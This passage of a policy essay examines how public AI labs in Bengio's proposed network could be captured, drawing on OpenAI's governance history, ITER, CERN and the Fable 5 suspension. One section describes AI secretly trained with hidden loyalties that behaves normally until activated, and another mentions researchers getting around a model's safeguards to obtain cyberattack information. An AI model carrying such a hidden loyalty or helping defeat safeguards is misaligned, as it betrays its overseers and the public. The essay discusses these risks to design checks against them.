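Partnerships would spread LawZero's methods, but they would also give the companies some influence over LawZero. Bengio worries about capture, in which commercial or national interests divert a lab from its mission. A captured lab could do more damage than one that merely failed, because it would have a powerful AI, public money and permission to work in secret.

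### How a lab could lose its independence

#### Funders

A government can change a lab's mission without giving it an order. It might pay the lab to look for flaws in software that the country's hospitals use, then offer a larger grant to look for flaws in software that a rival's army uses. If the lab accepts, its best-funded staff will be working on attack rather than defense.

Something similar happened in the Manhattan Project. Many of the physicists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, and one of the physicists, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

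To make it harder for a funder to influence the lab's work, funders could give it grants that last several years and let its board divide the money between projects. The lab could also be required to show every funder the terms of any extra grant from one of them.

#### Suppliers

A chip or cloud company might start by offering a lab a discount. The lab's engineers then write their software for that company's machines, which makes switching expensive. When the contract comes up for renewal, the company can ask for early access to the lab's models or a say in its plans.

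Microsoft's deal with OpenAI shows how much a supplier can gain. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from it. A lab in Bengio's network could never accept such terms, because it would be giving its secrets to a frontier developer.

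Buying its own machines, or paying full price to two suppliers, would protect the lab's independence. Computing costs $1.4 billion a year in the rough budget for a lab at the 2025 frontier, so turning down a 25% discount would cost $350 million a year, which the funders would have to cover.

#### Security clearances

If the research is classified, a security agency can remove a researcher by withdrawing her clearance, even if the lab's board wants to keep her. It can also delay a foreign inspector's application until the inspection no longer matters.

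In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, one day before it expired. He could no longer advise the government on secret weapons, because that work required a clearance. The case against him concerned his old ties to communists, but also his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled the decision in 2022.

The member countries could agree to accept each other's clearances and to let a panel from several countries hear appeals. Classifying less of the research would help too.

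#### Staff and leaders

A lab's staff can drift from its mission without deciding to abandon it. They make one compromise to stay competitive, the colleagues who object leave, and fewer people remain to oppose the next one.

Directors with nothing to gain from the compromise might stop this. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how Anthropic, a publicly traded company, tries to get such directors. A trust designed for five people with no financial interest in the company can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. But the founders helped choose the first trustees and hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A public lab could improve on it by having outside bodies choose the trustees for fixed terms.

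### How OpenAI changed

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a frontier lab drifting from its original aim, which was close to Bengio's. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world.

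In its founding announcement that December, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would share any patents and encourage its researchers to publish. Donors, including Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Bengio was one of the advisers.

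#### The need for capital

OpenAI (2024) later published many of the founders' emails. Musk was suing it at the time, so the selection probably favours OpenAI, but the emails still show how quickly the founders' view of costs changed.

In June 2017 the research director, Ilya Sutskever, reported that competing now took a computer cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. The purchase would cost at most $12 million, but he expected spending to grow exponentially and thought AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware, ten times what the donors had committed.

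Many corporate rivals also paid less than market rates for computing because they belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses (Fortune, 2019). In December 2018, when Altman was negotiating a switch to Microsoft, OpenAI was still renting computers from Google, the company it was supposed to counterbalance.

In July 2017 Greg Brockman, another founder, set out three steps for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". OpenAI has not taken the third step, but Brockman evidently doubted that private money would be enough.

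The founders then argued over control. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the new company. Sutskever and Brockman refused, explaining in an email that they feared he could end up with absolute control of AGI. In the same email, they admitted that "the idea of financial return" had been driving their own decisions during the talks. OpenAI still created a for-profit arm eighteen months later.

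Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), he had argued that OpenAI should join his car company, Tesla, although he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of being "a counterweight to Google".

#### The company inside the nonprofit

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions it needed. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) listed several safeguards: the nonprofit's board controlled the company, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

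OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. Still, the board could not enforce its decision, even though it had full legal authority to choose the chief executive.

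OpenAI then tried to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to change the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025), and it completed the restructuring in October.

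| | 2015 | 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Nonprofit | Capped-profit company under the nonprofit | Public benefit corporation under the nonprofit |
| Main source of new money | Donations | Investment | Investment and sales |
| Investors' profit | None | Capped, at 100 times for the first round | No cap |
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, for both bodies |

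#### Who controls OpenAI now

On paper, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires those directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. A safety committee of the Foundation can block a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

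The weak point is that the Foundation and the company have largely the same directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom were also to sit on the company's board, leaving them to supervise themselves. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The Foundation's board could also choose to give up the special shares that give it control.

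The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid a fight. Its assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140 billion of that was equity in the company. If stopping a release cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in grants that year.

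Other owners hold more of OpenAI than the Foundation does. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27%, the Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. OpenAI also constantly needs new funding. It is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Directors who alarm investors will find it harder to raise that money.

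Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. In 2023, however, the board at least tried to overrule the company's leader. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), also critical, calls the final restructuring contrary to the charity's mission but much better than OpenAI's first plan. The attorneys general won 20 concessions, which nobody inside OpenAI had managed to do.

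The jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The lawsuit might otherwise have settled whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a duty to the charity. The court had to consider whether their messages to Musk had created a charitable trust and whether the restructuring had violated it (Fortune, 2026).

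#### Lessons for a public lab

OpenAI's founders expected a billion dollars to last for years, but within two years they thought they needed ten times as much. A public lab with a fixed grant would face the same choice between falling behind and finding a richer partner. Its funders should decide in advance which it will do. If they would rather the lab fell behind than sold a stake, they need to write that into its charter before anyone is tempted to sell.

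The 2023 crisis is also partly relevant to public labs. A board has little power over staff who can all get another job the next day. A public lab's researchers would have no shares to protect, so they would have less financial reason to revolt, but companies could outbid their employer even more easily. Funders could reduce the damage from a mass departure by ensuring that the lab keeps its models, its machines and a second team that can run them.

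The biggest difference between a public lab and OpenAI is who can end it. OpenAI's investors want it to survive because they own part of it. A government that loses interest in a public lab can stop funding it, and the lab would have no product revenue to replace the money. Public funding would free the lab from having to make a profit, but the lab would be under pressure to please ministers.

OpenAI improved its terms only after outside officials with legal powers intervened. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. A lab that works for several countries would need someone in a similar position, with access to its secrets.

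### Testing Bengio's safeguards

Bengio's safeguards against capture are jointly negotiated funding, a ban on seeking dominance and multilateral checks.

Joint funding protects a lab's income better than the other things it depends on. If five countries each pay a fifth of a lab's costs and one withdraws over a dispute, the lab loses 20% of its income, but it also loses all its computing power if that country hosts its only data centre.

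LawZero would already be exposed in this way, because Canada and Germany both fund it but only Canada will host its computers. LawZero describes this as anchoring its critical infrastructure in Canada, and according to BetaKit, the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants safe AI built "on Canadian terms". If the two governments had a dispute, Germany could withhold its share of the money, but Canada could cut off the computers. A country that provides no funding could also affect a lab, since any lab that uses American chips depends on US export law.

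| What the lab needs | Who could withhold it | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Each funder, up to its own share | Grants for several years and a cash reserve |
| Chips | The maker, or a government that controls exports | Chips the lab owns, from more than one maker |
| Buildings and power | The host country | A smaller second site in another member country |
| Clearances | The host's security agencies | Mutual recognition and an appeals panel |

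A second site would cost money and give thieves another target, but it need not run at full size. If it held an encrypted copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model, the lab could keep its defences working while it looked for a new home. Several members could each hold part of the key, so the second host could not take the model for itself.

The ban on dominance also needs more precise wording, because a government can present almost any weapon as defensive by calling it a deterrent. A rule against giving one government a capability that other members do not get would be easier to check, since inspectors would only need to compare what each government had received. Members could still want the same advantage over a non-member, so the charter would also have to name forbidden work, such as building tools to break into another country's power grid.

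Promises that depend on the judgement of a lab's leaders are weaker. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that put safety at risk. It has never merged with one, and no outsider could prove that the right moment had come. A duty to pause when an independent auditor reports a particular danger is harder to dispute.

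### Federal research centres in the United States

The United States has long paid outside organisations to run secret research. It has about 40 federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which universities, nonprofits or companies manage under contract. They include Los Alamos, Livermore and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages.

An FFRDC does long-term work for a sponsoring agency and can see sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor could not. In return, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, requires it to avoid conflicts of interest and bars it from using its privileged access to compete with private firms. An agreement lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the agency must review whether it still needs the centre and whether the centre is efficient and has remained objective.

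These rules deal well with suppliers and poor management. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006, when the government gave the contract to a new partnership after a series of security and management failures. The lab kept running with most of its staff. An umbrella organisation could copy this by owning a lab's machines and models and replacing the managers if they strayed from the lab's mission.

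American law also protects some of the experts' judgements. Every year the directors of the nuclear weapons labs report on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and the energy and defence secretaries must pass those reports to the president unchanged. A director of an AI lab could likewise have the right to send an unedited warning to every member government. This would be cheap and would make it much harder for a host government to hide an accident.

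FFRDCs are much less independent of their sponsors' aims. The Department of Energy decides what the weapons labs are for, and a lab that refused to work on weapons would lose its reason to exist. Budgets also limit their independence. In February 2024 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory laid off about 530 people, 8% of its staff, because it expected much less money for a mission to bring back samples from Mars. Congress controlled the mission's funding, although the lab's scientists could speak freely about whether the mission would work.

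An FFRDC is therefore a good model for managing one of Bengio's labs but a poor one for controlling its purpose, because an FFRDC has a single sponsor. The United States has not tried sharing that role among several governments.

### Whether a few officials could use the labs to seize power

The worst form of capture would be a group of officials using a lab's AI against their own country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) explains why AI could make this easier. People who want to seize power have always needed many others to obey them. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials might not refuse.

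Davidson and colleagues describe three main dangers. Leaders could openly replace people with AI that obeys only them. Someone could secretly train an AI to be loyal to them and to behave normally until they need it. Or a small group could get exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They want developers to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several independent groups to have access to the strongest capabilities.

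Bengio's network would help most with secret loyalties. Researchers from a lab in another country could examine a model before an agency used it, so anyone who had planted a secret loyalty would have to fool or recruit them too. That would take much more effort than fooling colleagues who all answer to the same minister. This check would work only if the outside researchers could study the model closely enough to find something its makers had deliberately hidden, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

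The network would do less to stop a coup at home than to protect other countries from the new rulers, because the plotters would need only the lab in their own country. Labs in Tokyo and Berlin could expose false messages or help the opposition protect its computers, but they could not stop armed drones in Ottawa. More labs might also make a coup somewhere more likely. Suppose a public frontier lab adds a 1% chance of a coup in its country over ten years. With labs in five countries, the chance of at least one such coup would be 4.9%. The 1% is invented, and the real figure may be close to zero in countries whose armies can already buy similar AI from companies, but the risk is a reason to be careful about what the labs hand over.

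A government should never be able to switch off a model's refusals by itself. The lab could run its models on its own machines and keep a log of every request, which a court, the opposition and inspectors from another member could read. An agency would still get help against a cyberattack, but officials who asked for a list of journalists' weak points would leave a record. Emergencies are harder to handle because people planning a coup often claim to be responding to one. The inspectors would therefore need to see the log during the crisis, not a year later.

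### Whether large companies would benefit most

Some critics of public spending on AI expect the largest technology companies to get most of the benefit. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of those companies, and Data & Society, another research institute, made this argument in 2021. Their paper, *Democratize AI?*, responded to the proposed National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give academics computing power and data. They expected the government to rent much of the computing from the big cloud companies, which would strengthen the firms the plan was supposed to counterbalance.

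The Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopolies, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) argues that a few companies already control much of what AI developers need, including cloud computing, and that governments should use competition law and their other existing powers against that control. On this view, public money spent before the market changes will go to those same companies.

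Neither group was writing about Bengio's network, but their point about money applies to it. In the rough budget for a public lab, nearly 90% of the spending goes to suppliers of chips and data centres. Two such companies are founding partners of the European lab, and Libnanews notes that the launch announcement does not specify how much of their contribution will be in cash.

Supporters of public labs can reply that selling something to a lab is different from controlling it. A hospital makes money for drug companies and still treats patients. Bengio's purpose depends on whether the supplier can see the research, choose the projects or switch off the machines, and a government can prohibit all three in the contract. The government can also own the data centre, although it will still have to buy chips from one of very few makers.

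Competition law would not replace the network either. Breaking up a cloud company might lower prices and make it easier for a lab to change suppliers, but the smaller companies would still have no duty to help contain a rival's rogue AI. Governments could both break up cloud companies and fund the labs, and cheaper computing would make the labs easier to afford.

The critics' argument is harder to answer for the safe by-products that Bengio wants the labs to share. If a lab released a better way of designing medicines, the companies with the most chips and customers could use it first and on the largest scale. Governments could make large companies pay for a licence and let universities, hospitals and small firms use the discovery for free. That would return some of the money to the public, but the labs would then earn income from large companies and have a reason to care what those companies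 want.

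## Agreement among the funding governments

Licence income is a minor part of what governments would have to agree on before any of Bengio's labs opened. He left most of the rest to the umbrella organisation, whose members would have to decide who joins, who pays, who hosts the labs, who sees the results, who can stop a lab and who may use a defensive AI in an emergency. Any government could stall the whole negotiation by refusing to agree on one of these.

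Three earlier science projects give some idea of how such negotiations go. CERN, the physics laboratory, is the model for Bengio's proposal. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003.

| | CERN | ITER | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 countries in 2025 | The EU, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea | About 20 labs in six countries |
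| Contributions | Cash, in proportion to national income | About 90% in parts and services. The EU covers 45% of construction and the others about 9% each | Each country's agencies and charities paid for its own labs |
| Votes | One per country | Unanimity on the biggest decisions | No treaty. The labs and their funders agreed the rules |
| Timing | Running since 1954 | First experiments slipped from 2016 to 2034 | Finished two years early |

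None of these projects had to keep a dangerous product secret, so each is a better guide to money and voting than to security.

### Who joins

A larger group of governments has more money, chips and researchers, but also more members that can object. CERN, for example, admits a new member only if every existing member agrees.

Politics can also keep out a capable country. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that the EU announced its own "CERN for AI" and then said such initiatives are normally for EU countries. Switzerland hosts the original CERN and is strong in AI research, but its talks with the EU on their wider relationship had collapsed in 2021. Bengio's network could likewise lose a capable member over a dispute about trade or migration.

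Removing a member is harder than admitting one. The EU can suspend the voting rights of a country that abandons democracy only if all the others agree, and for years Hungary and Poland protected each other. CERN needs only a two-thirds vote to expel a member that breaks its obligations. The network should adopt CERN's rule, because Bengio designed it to survive the collapse of a democracy, among other dangers.

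### Who pays

Protection from a rogue AI benefits even countries that paid nothing for it, which tempts each government to let the others pay. Suppose one frontier lab costs $10 billion a year, the rough estimate for mid-2027, and gives each of five equal countries protection worth $4 billion. If the five split the cost equally, each pays $2 billion.

If one country drops out, the other four pay $2.5 billion each, which is still worth it. If a second leaves, the remaining three pay $3.3 billion each, which is barely worth it. If a third leaves, the last two would have to pay $5 billion each, and the lab closes. Each government therefore has a reason to be one of the first two to leave. The umbrella organisation can reduce this incentive by reserving some benefits for members that pay, such as the use of the labs' models or a say in where the next data centre goes.

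CERN's formula works partly because no member is far larger than the rest. Germany, the biggest contributor, pays about a fifth and has one vote. Under the same formula, the United States would pay nearly 60% of the cost of a G7 network and have one vote in seven, which Congress would be unlikely to accept.

#### Paying in parts

ITER's members mostly build components at home, which keeps the money and jobs in their own countries. Europe made ten of the reactor's 19 largest magnet coils and Japan made nine. But one member's late or faulty part can delay the whole project. Sections of the main vessel arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned, and repairs took years. Such problems, the pandemic and the difficulty of building the first machine of its kind have all contributed to the rise in the estimated cost from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion.

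Computing time would be easier to pool than magnets. An hour on a chip in Finland can replace an hour in Italy for many experiments, although a large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together. But a government could meet a quota of GPU-hours with computers it was about to retire. In the earlier estimates for the European lab, a newer chip did eight times as much work per hour as an old one, so pledges should count operations instead of hours. Libnanews notes that the seven European states have not announced how they will divide the hours among themselves.

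Governments will also want contracts for their own companies. If a country has received less than its fair share of CERN's contracts, a company from that country whose bid is within 20% of the lowest can win by matching the lowest price, so CERN pays no more. The network could use the same rule for building data centres, which would cost much less than giving every member a frontier-sized data centre of its own.

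Even a treaty does not guarantee payment, so money paid in advance is safer than a promise to pay later. Under the ITER agreement, a country that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs. But for 2008 the US government asked Congress for $160 million for ITER and got $10.7 million, and the other members could do little about it.

### Who hosts

The ITER negotiators were deadlocked for about 18 months over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan. In 2005, Japan accepted the French site in return for a large share of the staff posts, the right to choose the first director-general, and research facilities in Japan that Europe would help fund.

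Bengio's network needs several labs, so more countries could host one, but the sites would not be equally attractive. The country with the biggest data centre would get the most investment and the most power to cut off the others' access, so governments would probably argue longest over who hosts it.

The members would also have to decide how much authority a host country has over its lab. CERN's founders chose Switzerland for its neutrality, and neither Swiss nor French police may enter the site without the director-general's consent, which protects CERN from its hosts. A government would find it much harder to accept that rule for a lab that holds dangerous AI, because its own inspectors could not enter freely.

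### Who sees the results

The Human Genome Project took the simplest approach and shared its data with everyone. In 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that labs should publish longer stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours. Germany at first wanted to give its own companies early access but gave way under pressure from American and British partners.

The rule mattered more after 1998, when the scientist Craig Venter founded the company Celera to sequence the genome within three years at about a tenth of the public project's budget. The public labs sped up, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding within days. Celera could use the public data in its own version of the genome, but the public labs could not freely use Celera's data. The two sides still announced their first drafts together in June 2000.

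The Human Genome Project is the best precedent for a group of public labs keeping up with a fast private company. But its labs could divide the genome among themselves and were finished once they had read it, whereas a frontier lab has to catch up again every few months. Publishing everything also helped the public labs, because it limited what Celera, their private competitor, could own. The labs Bengio proposes cannot publish everything without revealing their defences to a rogue AI.

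A government might also be tempted to join Bengio's network, learn its secret training methods and leave. It could do this if the network shared results on the same terms as ITER, whose members share the project's know-how though most pay only 9% of the cost. The labs already have reasons to delay sharing their methods, and the umbrella organisation could also release each batch only to governments that had paid that year's contribution.

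A host government can overrule such an agreement. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving the AI Security Institute in Britain, one of the closest US allies, early access to models for safety testing.

### Who can stop a lab

In January 2022 France's nuclear safety regulator refused to let ITER start welding the main vessel, partly because of doubts about radiation shielding. ITER had agreed to obey French safety law, so one national regulator could hold up a project with seven members. That power is useful when the host country is careful, but it does not help if the host wants its lab to continue.

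The other members would then need to vote. Suppose there are seven, and each has an 80% chance of voting to stop a dangerous lab and a 10% chance of voting to stop a safe one. In the last column of the table, three members, perhaps the host and two close allies, always vote against stopping the lab.

| Votes needed | Dangerous lab stopped | Safe lab stopped by mistake | Dangerous lab stopped despite three protectors |
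|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 52% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 3% | 82% |
| 4 | 97% | 0.3% | 41% |
| 5 | 85% | Under 0.1% | 0% |
| 7 | 21% | Almost 0% | 0% |

The percentages are invented, and real votes would not be independent, because every government would read the same audit. But a two-thirds rule fails completely once three members put loyalty first, and giving every member a veto over stopping a lab is even worse.

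A lower bar could also be abused, because three governments could keep halting a lab out of envy or to win a concession on something else. One compromise would let any three members order a two-week pause while outside auditors investigate, and require a fourth vote to extend it. Each member could back only one such pause a year unless the auditors had found a real danger.

### Who may deploy a defensive AI

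CERN's council normally meets four times a year. A vote on that schedule would be far too slow against an AI that copies itself between countries in minutes, so governments would have to authorize a response before an attack.

NATO commanders can send fighter jets to meet an unidentified aircraft without waiting for the allies to vote, but the decision to shoot down a hijacked airliner stays with the national government. The network could likewise let a lab watch for attacks and isolate infected machines wherever the members had agreed in advance. Deleting data or shutting down a power station would need approval from a national official, who would be on call at all hours.

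Pilots can see what they are intercepting and turn back, but a defensive AI might make thousands of changes before anyone could check them. Its permission to act should therefore expire after about a day unless the affected government renews it.

Some governments would refuse to give permission in advance, for understandable reasons of sovereignty. A rogue AI could then hide in their networks while other countries cleaned up theirs. The umbrella organisation could make advance permission a condition of membership, but it could not require it of non-members.

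### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model worldwide. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's employees. To be sure of obeying it, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

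The US government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used the model to get information on carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on the model on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers began to regain access the next day. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restrictions the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

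The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it made an old worry concrete for America's allies. Nolan (2026) collected their reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to infrastructure that its owner can unplug. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for France and Europe to build their own frontier research capability.

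Others preferred to reduce the damage from a cut-off without joining the race. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller and more efficient models. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Valtonen, Finland's foreign minister, compared computing power to her country's emergency stockpiles. She wants Europe to have an assured supply, and stressed that this has nothing to do with a race for frontier AI. At the G7 summit that June, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that both sides gain when Europeans can use the best models, according to eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions*.

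The ban on foreign employees is the most worrying detail for Bengio's network. If the network had an American lab, a similar order could stop a Japanese researcher there from using a model she had helped to train, and stop the lab from showing it to its partners. A treaty could include an exemption, but an administration that believed national security was at stake might ignore it. Leaving out the United States would avoid this danger, but the network would lose most of the chips.

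### A coalition without the United States

In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026) worked out what it would take for middle powers to build their own frontier model. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, talent or industry to matter in AI. Leicht wrote just after the suspension, which he saw as a domestic security decision that hit the allies by accident.

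#### The members and the bill

Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, but he doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could also cooperate. Countries outside the core could buy guaranteed access to the model but would not get full votes, which would limit the number of vetoes.

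He estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and power grids | $13 billion |
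| Foreign AI agents to help write the code | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his figures for chips could be far off. At $125 billion a year, the project would cost about twelve times the earlier estimate for one public lab in 2027, mainly because he wants it to match the planned computing capacity of a whole American company.

*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of computing power, arguing that mid-sized economies could probably train frontier models by coordinating the chips they already have, plan to buy or could obtain. Even if the total is sufficient, each government would have to give up chips it had promised to its own universities and companies.

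#### Pressure to leave

Leicht thinks the United States would try to get members to leave one at a time. It could offer Britain, for example, huge investment in data centres and an exemption from export controls. It could also threaten a country's trade or defence. He proposes that members commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start, so that no departing member could take them back. Members would also own shares in the lab and lose their investment if they left early.

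Suppose Australia promises $40 billion, roughly in proportion to the size of its economy, in four equal yearly payments. After the first payment it could leave and save $30 billion. If it had put all $40 billion into a locked fund at the start, leaving would save nothing, so the United States would have to offer $30 billion more to persuade it to leave. A locked fund works better for cash than for data centres, because a member that hosts a data centre can leave and keep the chips.

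The project would also need to buy American chips. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to restrict the machines and materials that chipmakers need if Washington blocks the chips. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. He hopes that Nvidia, which depends on those supplies, would then lobby on the coalition's behalf. He admits that this is very risky because it would use up much of the coalition's bargaining power.

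In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests that middle powers could instead use the same threat to win access to American models, and build their own only if that failed. This is cheaper and keeps the larger project possible, but Leicht now expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion to its cost, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*.

#### A plan or a proof that it cannot work

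Leicht expects some people to read the essay as a plan and others to take its price tag as proof that the idea would never work. He leans towards the second reading for now, predicting that no cabinet will approve $500 billion for what it still regards as a speculative technology. He would rather have allies negotiate access and make themselves useful to American companies, though he is uneasy about depending on a government he considers unreliable.

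Unlike Bengio's, his project is a single developer, organised like a company and meant to sell products eventually, so it would add only one more lab to the defence against rogue AI. He also argues that a lab that stays behind the frontier is hardly worth building. That is reasonable if the aim is to replace American AI altogether, but it applies much less to Bengio's aim, since a weaker lab can still do useful defensive work.

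But almost all of Leicht's account of the politics also applies to a network without the United States. Its members would get the same private offers and face the same shortage of chips, and the network would also need commitments that members would lose a lot by breaking.

### The countries left out

A secret group of rich democracies might make the world more dangerous for everyone, including its members. China could see the labs as an attempt at military dominance and speed up its own work. Poorer countries would have to trust decisions made without them. A weaker state might instead make what *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls the "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping the superpower will respect its independence after winning the race.

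In reply, Bengio proposes connecting the network to a global body, perhaps through the United Nations, and sharing some safety methods with every country. This would help states that build or run their own AI systems. But a country with few chips and few AI researchers would benefit more from a promise of emergency help than from a paper about safe training.

The network's members would have a selfish reason to make that promise. A rogue AI driven out of computers in Germany could hide in poorly protected ones in Kenya and come back later. Repairing software and removing infections abroad would protect both countries, and the labs could do this without revealing how their defensive AI works.

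Reassuring China would be more difficult. China joined the Human Genome Project late, in 1999, and sequenced about 1% of the genome, and both China and Russia are full members of ITER. But those projects had few secrets to protect from them. Bengio's labs could let China help set safety standards, warn it of accidents, and offer inspections that count chips without giving access to the models. Chinese officials might still suspect that the most important work was happening elsewhere. The global body would make the network less threatening, but probably not enough to stop China from preparing for the worst.

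### What governments have agreed so far

Canada and Germany have gone furthest towards jointly funding a lab like Bengio's. On 14 February 2026 their ministers signed a joint declaration of intent on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the declaration covers computing, research and training, and names LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. The funding for LawZero followed seven months later, so the alliance has had practical results. But the declaration is not a treaty, and the announcement doesn't mention voting rules, shared secrets or a way to stop a lab.

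According to Libnanews, the seven states behind the European Future AI Initiative plan to set up the public consortium that will own their lab as a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal body that EU states can create to run digital projects together. Other states could join later. Each state must still approve its own participation, and the organisers plan to name further contributors in the second quarter of 2027.

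A much larger group wants international oversight. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches certain capability levels. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

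Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call's first 22 supporters included the leaders of Canada, Germany, Australia, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The call is not binding and does not set the capability levels that would trigger a meeting. In October Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body with a narrower job, setting containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks and keeping a register of serious incidents.

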